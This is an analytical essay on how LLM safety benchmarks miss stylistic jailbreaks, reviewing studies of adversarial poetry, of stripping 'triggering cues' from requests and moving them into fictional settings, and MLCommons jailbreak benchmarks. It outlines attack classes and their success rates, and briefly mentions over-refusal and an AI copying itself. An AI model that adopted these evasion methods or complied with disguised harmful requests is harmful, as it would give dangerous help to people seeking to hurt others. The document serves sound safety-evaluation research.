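# Jailbreak styles that standard AI safety benchmarks miss

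## How safety benchmarks test refusals, and what a jailbreak is

A safety benchmark for a large language model is a fixed set of requests for harmful help and a rule for judging whether each answer is acceptable. Developers, buyers and regulators treat the scores as evidence that a chatbot will refuse requests such as help with a fraud. Most of the benchmark requests ask for the harmful thing outright, but a person who wants such help can word the request differently. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its safeguards should withhold.

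Some jailbreaks change only the manner of a request, turning it into a poem, a story or a scholarly exercise. They drew wide attention in late 2025, when *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reported that a group of 25 models gave unsafe answers far more often to verse than to the same requests in prose. If a model refuses the plain version of a request but answers the poem, its score on plain requests is a poor guide to how it will respond to a determined user. This is also a problem for regulators, because the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 expects developers of the most capable models to test them against attack.

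### Refusal training and filters

A language model is first trained to predict how a text will continue, and at that stage it will continue a request for a bomb recipe about as readily as a request for a bread recipe. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant that declines some requests. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Where the raters preferred a refusal, the language model becomes more likely to refuse. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a model for much of the rating. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and a model also makes the comparisons.

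Neither method adds a list of forbidden subjects to the program. The model learns a tendency from examples, and developers have to test it to find out how it will treat a request unlike any of them. Training the model to refuse anything unusual does not solve this problem, because it produces over-refusal, in which the model turns down a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

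A developer may place filters around the trained model. These are separate programs, often smaller language models called guard models, that check the user's message before it reaches the main model or check the answer before it reaches the user. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI also counts monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers as safeguards. Limits on who may use a model are safeguards too.

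A test therefore measures whatever system the tester connects to. According to the OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, a catalogue entry on the benchmark described below, the benchmark can run on a bare model or on a system with moderation filters around it. Two accurate scores for "the same model" may differ only because one test included the filters. Bisconti and colleagues used each provider's standard interface with its default safety settings, and did not test further layers that a company might build around a model in its own product.

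### One test item, from prompt to score

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, makes a good specimen, because later studies of stylistic jailbreaks took their plain requests from it. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, divide it into an assessment standard, sets of prompts, an evaluator, a grading scheme and the infrastructure that runs them. The standard defines 12 hazard categories, meaning classes of harmful subject matter:

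- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons;
- non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy;
- contextual hazards, which matter in some applications and not in others: sexual content and specialised advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral).

The English benchmark holds 24,000 prompts. Half form a practice set, and MLCommons keeps the other half confidential so that developers cannot train their models on the test. MLCommons released a tenth of the practice set to the public, which is 1,200 prompts, or 100 per hazard category. The later studies rewrote these public prompts. MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide for people who run the tests, pairs the public set with open-source evaluators and marks the results as not publishable, so an attack success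 rate in a research paper is not an AILuminate grade. MLCommons also discourages training on the public prompts but cannot prevent it. Such training would improve a model's results on the original prompts, but not necessarily on rewritten versions.

Each category contains prompts in the manner of two imagined users, with 600 prompts per user across the whole set. Bisconti and colleagues call these users unskilled and skilled, while Ghosh and colleagues call them "naive" and "knowledgable". The unskilled user asks directly. The skilled user knows a little about AI safety and adds a misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*, an account by a data company that worked on the prompts, also describes skilled users as trying to get round safety filters. Half of the supposedly plain baseline therefore already contains crude jailbreaks,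 which matters when a study compares "plain" with "adversarial" prompts. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the set does not include an expert who studies each refusal and tries again, and they leave that user to future versions.

Suppose one item, from the privacy category and in the unskilled manner, asks for a private person's home address. The software sends it to the model with no earlier conversation, which makes this a single-turn test, and records the answer. A judge, the person or model that labels answers, then compares the answer with the standard. The privacy standard allows publicly available information about someone, but not non-public details that could endanger their physical, digital or financial security. For most crimes, a model may describe the crime but not enable it, so it may explain what money laundering is but not help with it.

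The judge labels the answer, not the prompt. Refusals count as safe, as do replies that give only common knowledge. The standard also makes an exception for fiction, so a character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank, though the model may not urge the user to do so. This exception is sensible for ordinary prompts but awkward when an attacker uses fiction to jailbreak the model.

Human judges are too slow to label tens of thousands of answers, so language models do most of the labelling. AILuminate uses several models together and keeps their identities secret, because a developer who knew them could use the same models to filter its system's answers and get a perfect score even if the system wasn't perfectly safe. Bisconti and colleagues used three open-weight models, which anyone can download, took the majority label and had five people check 600 of the answers. Model judges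 sometimes label safe answers as unsafe and unsafe answers as safe.

The labels feed into the attack success rate, or ASR. For any set of answers X,

ASR(X) = (number of answers in X that the judge labels unsafe) ÷ (number of answers in X).

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 60 of the 1,200 public prompts, an ASR of 5%. Someone then rewrites every prompt in another style, and the model gives 300 unsafe answers, an ASR of 25%. That is a rise of 20 percentage points, or a fivefold increase. A model that went from 1% to 5% would also show a fivefold increase but a rise of only four points, so it matters which figure is reported. The average can also hide a category in which the model does much worse. If 60 of the 300 unsafe answers came from the 100 privacy prompts, the ASR would be 60% for privacy and about 22% for everything else.

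*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons that reports the same results as a safety score, which is one minus the share of violating answers. The score here is 95% before the rewriting and 75% after it, and the 20-point difference is called the resilience gap. MLCommons also publishes grades for its safety benchmark, most of which are relative to a reference system. According to MLCommons, a "Good" system gives between half and one and a half times as many violating answers as the reference system. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, fewer than 0.1% violating answers. A reader cannot calculate an ASR from a "Good" grade without knowing how the reference system did.

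### Hazards, attacks and the main kinds of jailbreak

Goel and colleagues define a jailbreak as user input meant to get round safety constraints. It is a type of prompt injection, in which the manipulative text can also come from a web page or document that the model reads. They quote a forthcoming update to an international standard on AI terminology, which states that jailbreaks "cannot be prevented entirely".

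*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hazards from attacks. A hazard is the kind of harm at stake, such as a privacy violation, and an attack is the means of bringing it about. One attack can lead to many hazards, and many attacks can lead to the same hazard. A benchmark may therefore cover all 12 hazard categories thoroughly and still try only one or two ways of asking.

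The ways of asking fall roughly into seven kinds:

- In role-play, the user gives the model a character or a fictional setting in which its ordinary rules supposedly do not apply.
- Persuasion offers the model reasons, statistics, urgency or appeals to sympathy, much as one might work on a reluctant clerk.
- Encoding hides the request in a cipher, a computer format or odd characters that a capable model can decode and a simple filter may not recognise.
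- Translation into a rare language takes advantage of a gap described in Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026): developers seldom do safety training outside English, and then only in a handful of widely used languages.
- Machine-optimised strings come from a program that searches for a sequence of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, that makes a compliant answer more probable when attached to the request.
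- A change of style puts the request into another tone, genre or framing and leaves its aim alone.
- Gradual conversation, the multi-turn kind, opens with innocent questions and approaches the harmful one by small steps.

Researchers classify jailbreaks in different ways. Goel and colleagues use three classes (templates, encodings and optimisation) and count rare languages as encodings. *Guarding the Guardrails*, whose classification accompanied an organised red-teaming challenge, lists seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. Maple and colleagues use four categories and require every prompt to belong to exactly one, so that two laboratories applying the scheme will count the same things. They exclude attacks that build gradually over a conversation and attacks across languages, partly because an attack that depends on the state of a conversation is hard to label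 and repeat. MLCommons (2026) stressed when it published the scheme that it is groundwork and not yet a benchmark.

A poem is hard to place in that scheme. Maple and colleagues have one family for rewordings that preserve the meaning of a request, and a harmful request in verse seems to belong there. They have another for prompts that put a harmless scene in front of a harmful core, which an allegorical poem also does. A test that samples attacks by category will include few poems if they don't clearly belong to any one category.

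### What sets a stylistic attack apart

Bisconti and colleagues withheld the poems they used as attacks and printed a harmless stand-in. It describes a baker who guards the heat of a secret oven, mentions flour, sugar and turning racks, and then tells the reader to "describe the method, line by measured line" for a layered cake. The real poems also build a short scene on metaphor and end in one explicit instruction. In those, the metaphor would stand for a dangerous process, and a model would have to interpret it to give dangerous help.

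The baker's poem changes the vocabulary and rhythm of the request and makes it resemble messages that usually come from people who want verse about ovens. It doesn't order the model to ignore its rules, give it a persona or claim special permission. It contains no cipher, and a person could write it without access to the model's inner workings. In practice the boundary with role-play is blurred, since a story can contain a character who asks the question, but a case without role-play isolates the effect of wording on a request whose purpose stays the same.

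That last condition needs checking, because a rewritten prompt that has lost its harmful aim can't test whether a model refuses harmful requests. When Bisconti and colleagues had a model turn the 1,200 AILuminate prompts into verse, they forbade it to add harmful content, checked whether each poem still belonged to its original hazard category and discarded the failures, fewer than 1%. A model may also miss the hidden request and reply with general remarks about the poem's imagery, which the study's scoring guide counts as safe. An attack succeeds only if the model both understands the hidden request and complies with it, so a low ASR can mean either that the model recognised the danger and declined or that it never understood the poem.

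### Red-teaming and fixed benchmarks

Red-teaming takes its name from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. In AI, people, or programs acting for them, play the attacker and look for ways to make a model fail. Red-teaming differs from a benchmark mainly in its use of feedback. A red-teamer reads the refusal, guesses what triggered it and changes the next attempt, whereas a benchmark sends every model the same prompts, fixed in advance.

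Because a benchmark stays the same, a tester can repeat it to compare models or successive versions of one model. Maple and colleagues criticise informal red-teaming for lacking this consistency: if the attacks change between two rounds, nobody can tell whether the model has become safer or the attacks were weaker. But a fixed list can reveal only the weaknesses its writers thought of. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, gives some idea of how much that leaves out. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques, and used it to look for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyber attacks. For some models, an attacker with the expertise to learn from what worked increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

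One reproducible success by a red team shows that a weakness exists, but a team that finds no weakness may have lacked the skill, time or imagination to find one.

The poetry study falls between the two methods. It applied one new attack to a fixed list, rewriting each of the 1,200 prompts in a single step and sending each version once. Its figures are therefore comparable across models, but they probably underestimate what a patient attacker could achieve, since someone who saw which poems failed could write better ones.

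## How standard benchmark prompts are worded

When a study rewrites harmful requests to get more unsafe answers, the size of the increase depends partly on the original prompts. If those were unusually easy to refuse, a modest disguise will look powerful. Much of the field has started from the same few prompt sets. AdvBench (Zou et al., 2023), published with work on machine-optimised strings, contains 520 requests. The standard part of HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) contains 200, and StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) contains 313, including 25 from AdvBench. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) count over 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives.

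### Incriminating phrases and near-copies

Golchin and Wetter first examined the text of AdvBench and HarmBench without running any model. They pooled the two sets and drew word clouds of the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases, leaving out filler and instructions such as "write". Phrases that signal criminal intent dominate the clouds. Some, such as "commit identity theft", signal it in any context. Others, such as "without getting caught" or a demand for step-by-step instructions, do so only beside a harmful request. Golchin and Wetter call both kinds triggering cues and argue that even a barely competent criminal would seldom write so openly.

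A word cloud shows which phrases are common, but not what share of the prompts contain any of them. Golchin and Wetter also had no sample of real attackers' messages to compare with the datasets, so their claim about how criminals write rests on older literature about deception and computer security. Some people surely do ask outright, so a benchmark should include direct requests, but it should also include indirect ones.

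The evidence of duplication is firmer. Golchin and Wetter used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning. For two prompts with embeddings a and b, the similarity score is

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. They counted a prompt as duplicated if at least one other prompt in the set reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench is near-identical to something else in AdvBench, and even at 0.99 the figure is over 11%. At a looser 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench is much less repetitive: 16% of its prompts have a near-copy at 0.85, against 3.5% for the matching mathematics sample.

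The comparison with GSM8K is a little unfair, because its mathematics problems are several sentences long and have their own names and objects, while AdvBench prompts are short and often start the same way. But that doesn't explain the near-copies at 0.99. AdvBench amounts to far fewer than 520 separate tests, because a model that refuses one request to hack a government database will probably refuse the others. Golchin and Wetter had 207 prompts left after keeping one from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9.

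### Removing the phrases

They then tested whether models still refuse when the incriminating language is removed. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, guided by hand-written examples, rewrote the prompts in two steps. It first replaced loaded words with neutral or favourable ones, or with a description where no such word exists. It then moved the people and institutions in the request into an invented setting, such as a game world, but kept the details that would make an answer usable in reality. Ten models answered the original and rewritten prompts, and GPT-5.1 also judged the answers.

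For an original prompt, an attack succeeded if the answer was unsafe. For a rewritten prompt, the answer also had to be practical, meaning that someone could apply it in the real world with reasonable adjustments. Despite this stricter test, the rewritten prompts had an attack success rate (ASR) many times higher than that of the originals.

| Prompt set | Prompts used | Mean ASR, original wording | Mean ASR, first rewriting | Mean ASR, last rewriting |
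|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 96.47% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 91.60% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 97.95% |

For the last column, GPT-5.1 was given its failed rewritings and tried again, writing up to three versions for AdvBench, five for HarmBench and four for StrongREJECT, counting the first. Most of the rise came with the first version, before any feedback.

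The effect also appeared in strong models. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers to the original AdvBench prompts but had an attack success rate (ASR) of 81.18% on the rewritten ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which has a reputation for over-refusal, went from 2.42% to 79.71%. The lowest first-round ASR for any model on any set was 70.5%. StrongREJECT was not used to design the method, so the result doesn't depend on quirks of the other two sets.

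However, none of the ten is among the leading models of late 2026, and Golchin and Wetter turned reasoning down or off where they could. A model that reasons through a request before answering might recognise more of the disguises.

### Whether the rewritten prompt asks for the same thing

Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals depend largely on triggering cues and much less on malicious intent. Their experiment can't establish that, because each rewriting changed the vocabulary and the setting together, and fictional settings were already a familiar jailbreak. A version with neutral words and a real-world setting would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one. Many of the sample rewritings are also much longer than the originals and specify the desired answer more closely, which could itself draw out more detail.

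A harder problem is that moving a request into a game world may change what the user is asking for. Golchin and Wetter tried to prevent this by telling the rewriter to preserve the malicious aim. They also gave the judge a written statement of that aim, with instructions to rate an answer as safer if it no longer served it. Yet one of their sample rewritings turns a request for a fraudulent message into a request for an example to use in a lesson on spotting fraud, which a security trainer might well ask for. The rewriting removed the openly criminal words that were the model's evidence of a criminal purpose. A model that answers may have missed a disguised threat, or it may have handled an ambiguous request as most users would want.

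The practicality test partly answers this objection, since working instructions for a crime are dangerous whatever story surrounds them. On average, the judge rated at least 98% of the unsafe answers as practical in every round. Golchin and Wetter compared the judge's labels with the majority view of three human experts on 100 answers and found 90% agreement on safety and 94% on practicality, higher than the experts' average agreement with one another (82% and 77%). But they note that one label was much more common than the other in this sample. A judge that nearly always chose the common label would agree with the experts most of the time, even if it couldn't tell good instructions from useless ones. Because GPT-5.1 both wrote the disguises and judged the answers, any tendency to treat a game scenario as equivalent to a real crime would affect both stages.

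These doubts are real but too small to overturn the result. If a quarter of the first-round successes on AdvBench were mistakes, the ASR would still be about 66%, against less than 4% for the original wording. So a low ASR on the original prompts shows that a model refuses people who announce a crime, but is weak evidence about how it treats people who don't. This holds whether the cause is the missing cues, the fictional setting or the lost evidence of purpose, although anyone trying to fix the model would need to know which.

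Golchin and Wetter suggest that developers' private tests and safety training probably rely on the same cues, since a method designed from public datasets worked on models from every developer they tried. This is plausible, but they had no access to those tests or training sets. Both work at Labelbox, which sells training data and labelling services to AI developers and could gain customers if free public datasets lost credibility. They published their prompts and settings, so other researchers can check the figures.

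The paper is also somewhat unfair to the benchmarks it criticises. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench to test attacks that attach a string to a plain request, and HarmBench is a framework for comparing automated red-teaming methods. Goel and colleagues count 18 jailbreak techniques in HarmBench, mostly templates and optimised strings, and 17 in StrongREJECT, including persuasion and encodings. The plain prompts in these benchmarks are starting points for attacks, so much of the criticism should go to people who run those prompts alone and report the result as a model's safety.

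### Benchmarks that include attacks

MLCommons released draft version 0.5 of the AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark in October 2025. The benchmark applies every attack in its collection to each of the 1,200 public AILuminate prompts and uses the same judge throughout. Its main result is the resilience gap, the drop in the share of safe answers from plain prompts to attacked ones.

Across 39 open-weight text models, Goel and colleagues found that 79.89% of answers were safe on the plain prompts and 60.07% were safe under attack. Every model's score fell. On the benchmark's five-step scale, 29 models dropped one grade, six dropped two and four kept their grade.

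A small gap can reflect a low safety score on plain prompts rather than resistance to attacks. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 hazard categories, 6.41 points, but also the lowest starting score, with only 59.28% safe answers. The gap also depends on which attacks are included. All tactics count equally, although two had a large effect and the weakest had almost none, so adding weak attacks makes the models look more resilient.

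Some of the gap may also come from the judge. Goel and colleagues tested it on 921 items that they had put through all the attack techniques, and it wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe answers as unsafe. On the plain prompts it flagged only about 20% of all answers, safe and unsafe together, so its false alarm rate must have been lower there. The extra false alarms under attack would widen the measured gap.

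The draft covers template attacks and encodings, all in a single turn. A typical template wraps a story or a claim of authority around the user's request, for instance by presenting it as material for a film. The request itself usually stays the same, including its incriminating phrases. An encoding hides those phrases in another script, cipher or language. A poem or a change of register replaces them with different words, and a model that resists templates and encodings could still fail to resist this rewording. MLCommons keeps its exact tactics secret, so outsiders can't rule out that a few of them rewrite the request.

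A year later, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reported a smaller average gap of 7.57 points, with unsafe answers rising from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% under attack. The new version used different attacks, a different judge, 264 prompts, and eight open-weight models in place of 39, so the smaller gap does not show that models improved. The gap was concentrated in the three models with at most 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Their mean gap was about 21 points, which implies that the five larger models averaged roughly zero.

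Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than on plain prompts. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations, including judge error and models failing to understand the transformed request. Another is that a model may have learnt to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Such a model would do well on familiar templates but would also tend to refuse harmless requests. Its training might not help with a harmful request written as a poem, which looks like an ordinary request for poetry.

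The new version is less informative about stylistic attacks than it could be. The reviewers who chose its starting prompts favoured short, direct and grammatically clear ones, because these are easier to transform consistently. This makes the experiment clean, but it keeps the baseline close to the blunt style of AdvBench. The attacks include at least one mechanism from each of the eight categories in MLCommons' classification. However, the team left one of the 12 attacks out of the results because of a limitation of the judge. That attack belonged to the category "Content Framing & Deception", which, judging by its name, is close to the stylistic attacks. Of the remaining attacks, role-play templates and those that put a request inside a fixed format had the highest success rates.

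Two academic benchmarks from 2024 vary the wording more directly. SORRY-Bench, by Xie and colleagues, supplements its plain requests with 20 linguistic variants, including slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, misspellings, role-play, several forms of persuasion, ciphers and translations. Slang and technical terms are true changes of style, but none of the variants uses verse. SG-Bench, by Mou and colleagues, tests whether safe behaviour carries over to other tasks, domains and forms of prompt, so it covers the setting of a harmful request as well as its phrasing.

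Human writers produced the most varied wording. For Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, ten full-time red-teamers wrote 1,000 prompts that included simple requests, stylised inputs and outputs, fiction and appeals to authority. Even the direct requests were often worded indirectly, with slang, memes or cultural references. The red-teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts from scratch, without targeting a particular model. The prompts averaged 290 characters, but those between 1,000 and 1,999 characters tended to be the most effective, perhaps because a fictional scene takes space to set up.

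The results were far less alarming than those of Golchin and Wetter. The best of eight models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave 8 highly harmful answers to the 1,000 prompts, and the worst, GPT-4o, gave 67. Part of the difference is that Scale AI counted an answer in this ranking only if three safety specialists agreed that it was highly harmful, and it put phishing emails, for example, in a lower class. Its writers also had no systematic method for removing every suspicious phrase from their prompts. Even so, varied and creative prompts, written once by skilled people, mostly failed, which suggests that not every departure from blunt wording will defeat a model.

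### Why a published list of attacks goes out of date

Scale AI retired the set in January 2025 without giving a reason. But any fixed set of attacks becomes less useful over time, and this happens faster if the set is public, as the AILuminate prompts are, because developers can train their models to pass it. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a study of benchmark reliability, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no protection against this decline.

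Attacks also weaken as models change. While preparing version 1.0, the MLCommons team could not always reproduce the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks. Some of those papers were several years old, and the models they tested may have been easier to break. Other attacks had been optimised against one family of models and transferred poorly to the rest. Differences in what counted as success also contributed. A benchmark that keeps such attacks will show growing resilience even if attackers have switched to more effective ones.

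MLCommons takes its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and does not invent new ones. A style can enter the benchmark only after someone has used and described it, so the list does not include the newest styles attackers use. For this reason, MLCommons plans to review its classification periodically as new strategies appear, while keeping it stable enough to compare results over time.

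Keeping a benchmark's attacks secret slows the decay because developers find it harder to train for the test, but a buyer or regulator who reads the score can't tell whether it covers verse, scholarly prose or neither. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts, its code and the specific attacks in each category, but lets authorised auditors and researchers examine them under controlled conditions. Scale AI shared its figures on which tactics worked against which model with developers but not with the public.

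Kinds of attack seem to age more slowly than individual prompts. In July 2026, FAR.AI used its recombining toolkit on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that already had a defence. Old classes of attack can still show which developers have not adopted those defences, if testers keep producing new examples.

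## Harmful requests rewritten as verse

Golchin and Wetter removed a request's incriminating words and also moved it into an invented world, so their results can't separate the effects of the two changes. *Adversarial Poetry* set out to change only the form of a request. Bisconti and colleagues released the study in November 2025 and revised it in January 2026. *AI models' safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes their group, Icaro Lab, as a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and DEXAI, an AI safety evaluation company. A company that sells evaluations may benefit if existing tests look inadequate, which is one reason to check the numbers closely.

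### One message and two experiments

The study's threat model assumes so little knowledge and ability that almost anyone with access to a model could carry out the attack. The attacker sends one text message and receives one answer. They can't change the developer's instructions to the model, adjust its settings, argue with a refusal or tailor the poem to a particular model. Each provider's default safety settings stay on.

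For one experiment, the team wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, modeled on the baker's poem. The poems cover cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, such as helping an AI system copy itself. The team gave each poem to 25 models, which produced 500 answers.

In the other experiment, the language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the 1,200 public AILuminate prompts as English verse, using five of the hand-written poems as style examples. The 25 models answered both the original prompts and the verse, giving about 60,000 answers in all. Only this experiment has a reported prose baseline, so only it can measure the effect of the rewriting.

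### What the models answered

The models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the hand-written poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20, and GPT-5 nano to none. On the AILuminate prompts, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose 34.99 percentage points, from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse. It rose in all 12 hazard categories, least for sexual content (24.64 points) and most for privacy (44.71 points).

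The results vary enormously by provider. In the table, the last column averages the results for each provider's models on the hand-written poems.

| Provider | Models tested | ASR, original prompts | ASR, same prompts in verse | Rise in points | ASR, hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek | 3 | 9.90% | 72.04% | 62.15 | 92% |
| Google | 3 | 8.86% | 65.76% | 56.91 | 88% |
| Qwen | 2 | 6.32% | 62.20% | 55.87 | 80% |
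| Mistral AI | 3 | 21.89% | 70.65% | 48.76 | 87% |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6.05% | 52.20% | 46.15 | 75% |
| Meta | 2 | 8.32% | 46.51% | 38.19 | 70% |
| xAI | 2 | 11.88% | 34.99% | 23.11 | 40% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1.76% | 8.71% | 6.95 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.11% | 5.24% | 3.12 | 30% |
| All | 25 | 8.08% | 43.07% | 34.99 | 62% |

Few models were near the 43% average. Eleven of the 25 gave unsafe answers to more than 60% of the automatically generated verse prompts, seven to less than 10%, and seven were in between. The average therefore depends heavily on which models were tested. It would have been much lower with more models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the other models would have been just as vulnerable.

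DeepSeek Chat v3.1 had the largest rise in attack success rate (ASR), from 8.81% in prose to 76.71% in verse. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model to do better on verse, with its ASR falling from 2.27% to 0.60%, or from roughly 27 unsafe answers to 7. But it failed on two of the 20 hand-written poems, so its very low rate on automated verse didn't make it safe against verse in general.

OpenAI's average ASR of 26% on the hand-written poems is misleading because it combines two groups of models with very different results. Its three GPT-5 models had ASRs of 10%, 5% and 0%, while its two open-weight models had 50% and 65%.

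### Where "up to 18 times" comes from

The abstract of the study advertises ASRs "up to 18 times higher" than in prose. That figure fits one model, Qwen3-Max, whose ASR went from 2.93% to 55.44%:

55.44 ÷ 2.93 ≈ 18.9.

The ratio for the overall averages is much smaller:

43.07 ÷ 8.08 ≈ 5.3.

Qwen3-Max has such a high ratio because it rarely gave unsafe answers to the original prompts. Its rate rose by 52.51 points, but nine other models had larger increases. DeepSeek Chat v3.1's rate rose by 15 points more than Qwen3-Max's, but its ratio is only 8.7 because it started from a higher rate. When the baseline is near zero, small errors in it also change the ratio a lot. If the judge had wrongly marked 2% of Qwen3-Max's prose answers as safe, the corrected ratio would be about 11.

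"About five times on average, from 8% to 43%" summarizes the study better than "up to 18 times", which is accurate only for the most extreme case. The variation between providers is more informative than either figure.

### Verse and the known jailbreaks

The draft MLCommons jailbreak benchmark started from the same 1,200 prompts, and known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 20.11% to 39.93%, a rise of 19.82 points. Verse raised the share by 34.99 points, so it appears to have been nearly twice as effective.

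The results are less comparable than the shared prompts suggest. MLCommons tested only open-weight models, while just over half of the models in the poetry study are proprietary. MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, omits the models' names, so outsiders can't match them individually with those in the poetry study. The different mix of models probably doesn't exaggerate the effect of verse, however, because the dozen open-weight models in the poetry study had an average rise of about 44 points, more than the average for all 25.

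The judges differed too. Bisconti and colleagues infer from their lower baseline that their labelling was less likely to call an answer unsafe. That is plausible, since even their open-weight models had an average ASR of only about 10% on the original prompts, half of what MLCommons found. But some of those models may have been safer than the ones MLCommons chose.

MLCommons also averaged over strong and weak attacks, while verse is a single attack, so the best of the known jailbreaks may have matched verse. The 7.57-point rise that Maple and colleagues reported for version 1.0 is even less comparable, because that version didn't use the full set of 1,200 prompts either.

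The poetry study describes the effect of verse as similar in size to that of the MLCommons attacks in one passage, and as significantly larger in another. Even the more cautious description makes the result important, because a one-step rewriting that wasn't tuned to any model did at least about as well as an average established jailbreak.

### What the design can support

The 62% result is the most quoted and the weaker of the two. Bisconti and colleagues planned to pair each poem with a prose request of the same meaning, but they report no prose results for the 20 hand-written poems, so some of the requests might have succeeded without the verse. The two poems with the highest ASR, 84% each, concern code injection and password cracking. Security courses teach both subjects, and a model might readily answer plain questions about them.

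A later paper from the same lab, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso et al., 2026), makes this worry more concrete. It tested one model, Qwen3-14B, on 20 pairs of poems and prose requests across the same four subjects, with the answers labelled by hand. Seven of the poems and six of the prose requests drew unsafe answers. Twenty pairs and one model are too few to show that verse made no difference. The paper also doesn't identify the poems as those from the original study, where a larger related model, Qwen3-32B, failed on 14 of 20. Still, the result is a clear example of poems having a high ASR, little of which is due to the verse.

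The hand-written set is also too small to support its finer claims. Each risk subtype rests on one poem, so its ASR reflects that poem's wording as much as its subject. Two poems about centrifuges for nuclear material have ASRs of 56% and 40%, so a 16-point gap between poems on different subjects may have nothing to do with the subjects. The figures for individual models are also rough. A model that fails on one poem in ten would still get through 20 poems without a failure about 12% of the time, so GPT-5 nano's perfect result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the model is immune.

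Federico Pierucci, who co-wrote the study, told DW in *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the hand-written poems were the most effective and that humans are apparently still better at writing poetry. The average attack success rates of 62% for hand-written poems and 43% for automated verse don't establish this, because the two sets contain different requests. The seven hand-written poems on weapons of mass destruction averaged about 53%, against 45% for automated verse in AILuminate's weapons category. Most of the remaining advantage comes from the six hand-written poems on cyber attacks, which averaged 78% and have no close counterpart among AILuminate's categories.

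The automated experiment is much stronger evidence, since it has 1,200 pairs per model and a rise far too large to be chance. Its weakness is that one model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the verse, following one set of instructions. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that another writer or different instructions could give different figures. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the models tested and one of the three judges. DeepSeek's models did worst on the verse it wrote, but they also did worst on the poems that people wrote, so the choice of writer can't fully explain their results.

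The rewriting may have changed more than the form. Bisconti and colleagues say they told DeepSeek-R1 not to enrich the harmful content. Sorokoletova and colleagues later repeated the conversion and published their instructions, which also require the poems to ask for practical guidance. If the original study used similar instructions, some of its poems may have asked for more usable help than the prompts they came from. In the later dataset, the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. A useful control would have been to have the same model rewrite each prompt as prose of the same length as the poem, with equally indirect wording but no metaphor or line breaks. Without that control, the 35-point rise measures the effect of everything DeepSeek-R1 changed, not only the switch to verse.

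Soon after the study appeared, the Brazilian linguist João Queiroz raised a related objection in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025). Queiroz points out that the team treated "poetry" as one thing and didn't vary metre, rhyme or figures of speech separately, so the success might come from the complexity or novelty of the wording. Queiroz also criticises the use of language models both to write the verse and to judge the answers, and the lack of results by model and hazard category. The revised version does contain those results.

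### Unpublished poems and mismatched figures

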